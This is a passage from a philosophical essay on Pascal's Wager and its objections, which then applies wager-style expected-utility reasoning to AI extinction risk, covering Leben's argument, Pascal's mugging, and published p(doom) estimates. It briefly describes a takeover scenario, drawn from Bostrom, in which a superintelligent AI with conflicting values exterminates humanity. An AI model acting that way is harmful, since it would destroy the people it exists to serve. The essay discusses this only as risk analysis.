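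Schlesinger tried to raise the probability of theism with the principle of sufficient reason. Saka replies that people who accept a strong enough form of that principle are probably theists already and do not need the Wager, while people who reject it will not think that it makes God more probable than non-theistic Buddhism. He says that Schlesinger's appeals to testimony, simplicity and sublimity face similar challenges, and cites Robert Amico's *Pascal's wager revisited* (1994), which examines the joint essay. Saka's reply seems too quick against the argument from testimony, because a person can count a report as slight evidence without already believing it. It is stronger against the argument from simplicity, since someone who sees no reason to expect the universe to have a simple ultimate explanation has little reason to prefer a simple god.

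A defender of the Wager could also argue that someone loses little by betting against Buddhism. On many Buddhist accounts, a person who fails to attain nirvana is reborn and can try again, while a god who judges people after a single life gives no second chance. Someone who wants the best chance of winning eventually might then try the Christian bet first. This reply doesn't work against Saka's version if failure is final, and it has the odd result that a religion gives people less reason to bet on it first if it offers them more chances.

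Paul Bartha (2012) chooses among rivals differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the Wager as a series of decisions, with the bettor's credences changing after each round according to how good a bet each god appeared to be. He then accepts only those credences that the process would leave unchanged. Suppose two gods each save only their own followers, and the bettor gives them credences of 0.02 and 0.01. The first is twice as probable and twice as good a bet. If its share of the bettor's credence grows in proportion, it will be four times as probable as the second after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. Evidentialists object to this kind of change, since the bettor has learned nothing new about either god.

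### A god who dislikes wagerers

One version of the evidentialist objection concerns God's attitude to evidence. William James observed that God might not give the infinite reward to people who believe for Pascal's mercenary reasons. Mackie and Michael Martin went further and proposed the "Professor's God", who rewards people who humbly remain sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who become theists out of self-interest.

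Schlesinger answered in 1994 that the pleasure of salvation is "of the most exalted kind". If wanting it is greed at all, he wrote, it is "a noble greed that is to be acclaimed". He also argued that if God exists, no reasoning that leads people to believe in God can be bad. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka replies that this is true only if God cares about results alone. Perhaps God gives credit for a true belief only if the believer had good evidence. The objection then becomes another case of the many-gods objection, and the bettor has to ask how probable such a god is.

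Lycan and Schlesinger can rely less on testimony here than they could against Cargile's gods, because a god who objects to selfish worship has some basis in scripture. In the Gospels, Jesus condemns people who pray in order to be seen. Their best reply is that years of religious practice may change a person's motives as well as their beliefs. Someone who first went to mass for the reward may later go out of love for God. To exclude that person, a god would have to hold against them a motive they no longer have. That is possible, but it fits poorly with traditions that emphasize repentance, so the Professor's God remains a problem mainly for people whose motives never improve.

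### The duty to follow the evidence

The other version of the objection applies even if God is happy to reward wagerers. In 1877 the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who talked himself into trusting an unsafe ship and then sent it to sea full of passengers. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford also argued that people who believe on insufficient evidence harm society by making it more credulous.

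The argument from harm is weak against Pascal, because an infinite reward outweighs the harm of any finite amount of credulity. If there is a God who rewards belief, spreading that belief might be a great kindness. Clifford's case is stronger if the duty doesn't depend on consequences. Saka quotes G. E. Moore's phrase "absolutely wicked" for the view that basing belief on self-interest is wrong in itself. Saka expects utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, to side with Pascal, and Kantians and virtue ethicists to oppose him.

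Terence Penelhum raised a related objection in 1971. He argued that a divine plan that denies eternal happiness to honest unbelievers is immoral, and that anyone who adopts belief in God in order to benefit is complicit. Philip Quinn replied in 1994 that God may treat unbelievers justly and still give believers more than they deserve. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing in the Wager ensures that God does treat unbelievers justly.

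Lycan and Schlesinger's conclusion is about prudence, so an evidentialist can accept it and still deny that anyone should make the bet. The disagreement is over whether a prudential reason can ever outweigh the duty to follow evidence. In some cases it surely can. If a kidnapper threatened to kill a prisoner unless she took a pill that would make her believe the sky is green, few people would blame her for taking it. If the duty to follow evidence were absolute, she would have to refuse the pill, which is hard to believe.

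The Wager is harder to defend than the prisoner's choice, because the prisoner knows that the pill will work and that the false belief will do little harm. Lycan and Schlesinger's bettor thinks that God probably does not exist, and so expects to gain nothing by giving up a standard of honest belief, perhaps for a lifetime. The infinite prize outweighs this loss in the expected utility calculation, but an evidentialist may doubt that duties belong in that calculation. A bettor can avoid part of the conflict by acting as if God exists without trying to believe it, provided that God rewards the action.

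Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober (1994), whom Saka cites in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that the Wager may fail to persuade people and still be useful for assessing their prospects. If the decision table is right, believers have better prospects than unbelievers, whether they came to believe through effort, upbringing or luck. An evidentialist can accept this comparison because it includes no advice to change a belief. But Lycan and Schlesinger wanted to show that an unbeliever has reason to place the bet, and the comparison alone does not show this.

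## The Wager as a pattern for arguments about AI risk

Lycan and Schlesinger wrote about God, but others have made the same kind of calculation about different decisions. Hájek and Jackson list nuclear policy, abortion, global warming and AI research, among others. In 1985, for example, Anthony Kenny gave worldwide nuclear war a negative infinite utility.

"You Bet Your Life" has played very little part in arguments about AI. The clearest link is one clause in the philosopher Derek Leben's magazine article *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). Leben lists the essay among the "well-thought-out responses" to objections to the Wager, but says he finds the objections extremely effective. He sets that debate aside and uses only the structure of Pascal's argument. Hájek and Jackson discuss both Schlesinger's tie-breaker and AI but do not connect them, and they cite Schlesinger's 1994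 chapter, not the essay with Lycan. Noriega and Casanovas's *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering* also refers to Pascal in its title, but its subject is risk management.

### Leben's two catastrophes

Leben begins with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler sued to stop it because he feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. If any chance of an infinite loss were enough to forbid an action, Rössler should have won. Leben avoids this result by ignoring risks below a "plausibility threshold". He doesn't say where the threshold lies, but he suggests the black hole risk may fall below it and the risk from AI could be above it.

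The argument against creating AI then has three premises:

1. A plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite expected benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

Leben relies on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the third premise. A very powerful AI could have any of a wide variety of values, so its values would probably conflict with human ones, and exterminating humanity might be the easiest way to end the conflict. Leben finds all three premises credible. Hájek and Jackson report the argument as Leben's own view, but he goes on to argue for the opposite conclusion.

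Leben's reply to the argument comes from an Isaac Asimov story in which humanity spreads across the universe largely thanks to AI. Without AI, people may be unable to survive the threats they face. Extinction for lack of AI would be as bad as extinction caused by AI, and Leben thinks it is also plausible. He argues that the two infinite losses therefore cancel, leaving only finite considerations, such as an end to poverty, disease and warfare. These favour AI, so he concludes that creating it is always the better choice.

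Leben set aside the debate about the Wager, but his reply has the same form as the many-gods objection. If there might be a god who favours sceptics, unbelievers also have a chance of the infinite prize. Leben similarly argues that people who would leave AI unbuilt risk an infinite loss.

### Applying Schlesinger's rule

The two losses do not literally cancel. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.10 if people build AI and 0.02 if they don't, and let b stand for the finite benefits of AI. The expected utilities are

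- building AI: (0.10 × −∞) + b = −∞
- not building AI: 0.02 × −∞ = −∞.

The options tie regardless of b. Leben therefore needs an extra rule that lets finite benefits decide between infinitely bad prospects. Schlesinger also needed an extra rule, but his uses probability to decide.

Schlesinger stated his rule for prizes, and neither he, Lycan nor Leben applied it to AI, so this use goes beyond their arguments. Applied to losses, the rule favours the option least likely to end in disaster. With the figures above, it implies that people should not build AI. If the chance of extinction were 0.02 with AI and 0.10 without it, the rule would imply that they should. Finite benefits would matter only if the two chances were exactly equal.

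Probability seems the better guide. If the chance of extinction from building AI rose to 0.99 while the chance without it stayed at 0.02, Leben's reasoning would still favour building it, provided that 0.02 counts as plausible. Few people would accept a 0.99 chance of extinction for the sake of cures for diseases that they would probably not live to see.

The probability of extinction if AI is built has to include every cause, not just AI. If AI removed half of the 0.02 risk from other threats and added a 0.09 risk of its own, the total would be about 0.10. Leben is right that critics of AI often forget the other threats, but that is only a reason to compare the total risk with AI to the total risk without it.

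His table also leaves out the option of building AI later, once people know how to make it safer, much as Pascal's left out the coin toss. If waiting carried a 0.005 chance of extinction from other causes but reduced the risk from AI from 0.10 to 0.04, the combined risk would be about 0.045, less than half the risk of building now. So someone who thinks humanity cannot survive for ever without AI might still oppose building it soon.

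### A large finite loss

The second premise is doubtful. Leben says that extinction would destroy everything people know and care about, but "everything" may still be a finite amount. As with Pascal's heaven, a large finite value does the same work. If extinction is a loss of L, then in the first example not building AI is better when

(0.10 − 0.02) × L > b,

or when L is more than 12.5 times b. If L is enormous, the choice depends almost entirely on which probability is higher, as it did in Duncan's version of the Wager.

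*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quantifies this trade-off. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In the paper's model, a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction from AI only if it were below 0.28 per cent. This treats extinction as roughly 350 times as bad as the benefits are good. If the risk were permanent and grew as people became richer, the planner would never accept it. Even on the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. These results depend on how the model values wealth against survival, but they don't assume that any outcome has infinite value.

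### Current estimates

Many people have published estimates of the risk from AI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, backed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low but worries about superintelligence that could emerge once AI systems start improving themselves.

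Other estimates are in the same range or higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent.

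These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers ten years and Irving's has no stated deadline, while Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios adds that 10 per cent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. More importantly for Leben's argument, none of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction *without* advanced AI. Someone who accepts 10 per cent for AI should still build it if they expect a 15 per cent chance of extinction otherwise, though 15 per cent would be a very pessimistic estimate of the risk from wars and pandemics over the next decade.

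### Pascal's mugging

If a large finite loss can replace an infinite one, a different problem arises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom retold it in 2009. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth, so the expected payoff is

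1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days.

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more. Hájek and Jackson point out that the mugger isn't necessary, since any stranger has some tiny chance of having such powers. By the same arithmetic, Pascal should go up to strangers and offer them his wallet.

Philosophers call the general view behind this "fanaticism". It holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, some greater finite good is worth more at that probability than the first good is for certain. Hájek and Jackson compare a donation that is sure to save 1,000 people from malaria with one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion. The second saves 100,000 lives in expectation, but many people would choose the first.

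Leben's threshold is one way to escape the mugger, because it lets people treat very small probabilities as zero. It is hard to say where the threshold should be. The risk of dying from crossing a road once without looking is very small, but it becomes substantial over a lifetime of doing so. Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. A threshold would also be awkward for Lycan and Schlesinger, who wanted the Wager to work for people with very low credences.

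### Is AI risk Pascalian?

The writer Cory Doctorow compared worries about AI to the Wager in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after a panel discussion in Montreal with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had insisted that it was irresponsible not to take precautions, because superhuman AI might do terrible things. Doctorow objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create a godlike AI, and he sees no point at which they would have to admit failure.

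That is a fair question to put to investors, but Bengio was arguing for precautions, which can be worthwhile even if nobody ever learns whether they were needed. Most pilots who train for engine failure never have one. Doctorow's objection is more serious if the stakes are infinite, since no amount of spending would then be too much. If the loss L is finite, a precaution that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.01 is worth at most a hundredth of L.

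In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan objects to the comparison. When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, they gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then argued that the future is so large that even this chance matters. Brennan's own estimate is "maybe 1%", roughly the proportion of people in the United States who are in prison, and people reason about chances of that size all the time. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar point by noting that Russian roulette does not become safe when the gun has more than ten chambers.

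Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, replies that the relevant probability is the chance that one's action makes a difference, not the chance of the bad outcome. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss for heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly cannot affect the coin. Similarly, a 10 per cent risk of extinction gives someone little reason to work on AI safety if their work has practically no chance of preventing it.

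Thornley does not think the chance is that small. He argues that most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company, so their influence may be considerable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) illustrates the possible scale with a calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Divided equally among 10,000 mathematicians, that reduction would give each a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction, or about 800 lives saved in expectation. That chance is very small, but it is a billion times greater than the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

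The 0.1 per cent is only a supposition, however, and safety work may also do harm, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. A person choosing a career should subtract the chance of causing the disaster from the chance of averting it, and it may be hard to tell which is larger.

Brennan and Thornley can both be right, because they address different decisions. Brennan's main conclusion is that governments should regulate a technology that might kill everyone. A government that could stop the building of AI would change the chance of extinction by the whole difference between the two options, 0.08 in the example above, so its choice is not Pascalian. Thornley's point applies to one person deciding how to spend a career or a donation, and whether that choice is Pascalian depends on what the person can do.

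### Evidence and belief

Lycan and Schlesinger's demand for some evidence, like their tie-breaker, carries over to AI. Brennan distinguishes between technologies much as Lycan and Schlesinger distinguished between established and invented gods. Some AI developers say that AI might kill everyone, whereas nobody working on malaria vaccines worries about creating giant mosquitoes. Being able to invent a disaster for any technology doesn't make all the disasters equally probable.

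Testimony counts as evidence only if people are more likely to give it when it is true. A mugger who wants a wallet will promise happy days whether or not he can deliver them, so his promise is almost no evidence. Hubinger's warning seems unlikely to have been marketing, because he also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, which would tend to put investors off. Axios reports that some people dismissed the warning as marketing, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. Selection bias is a better reason for caution, and it weakens religious testimony too. Brennan notes that people who expect AI to be catastrophic are more likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of the field will overstate how many informed people agree.

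The investor Marc Andreessen asks for much stronger proof. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, claims that AI will destroy humanity are unfalsifiable, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. That may be a reasonable standard for *believing* that AI will destroy humanity, but it is too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. A 1 per cent chance could justify precautions, and it doesn't take extraordinary proof to think that something has a 1 per cent chance of happening.

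For the same reason, the essay's defence of believing for gain isn't needed here. A government can require safety tests without believing that disaster is coming, just as people insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. Nobody has to cultivate a belief by the equivalent of going to mass, so evidentialists have nothing to object to. If anything, people are tempted to avoid believing. Gowers admits that he had resisted thinking about extinction from AI, partly because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he might then face.
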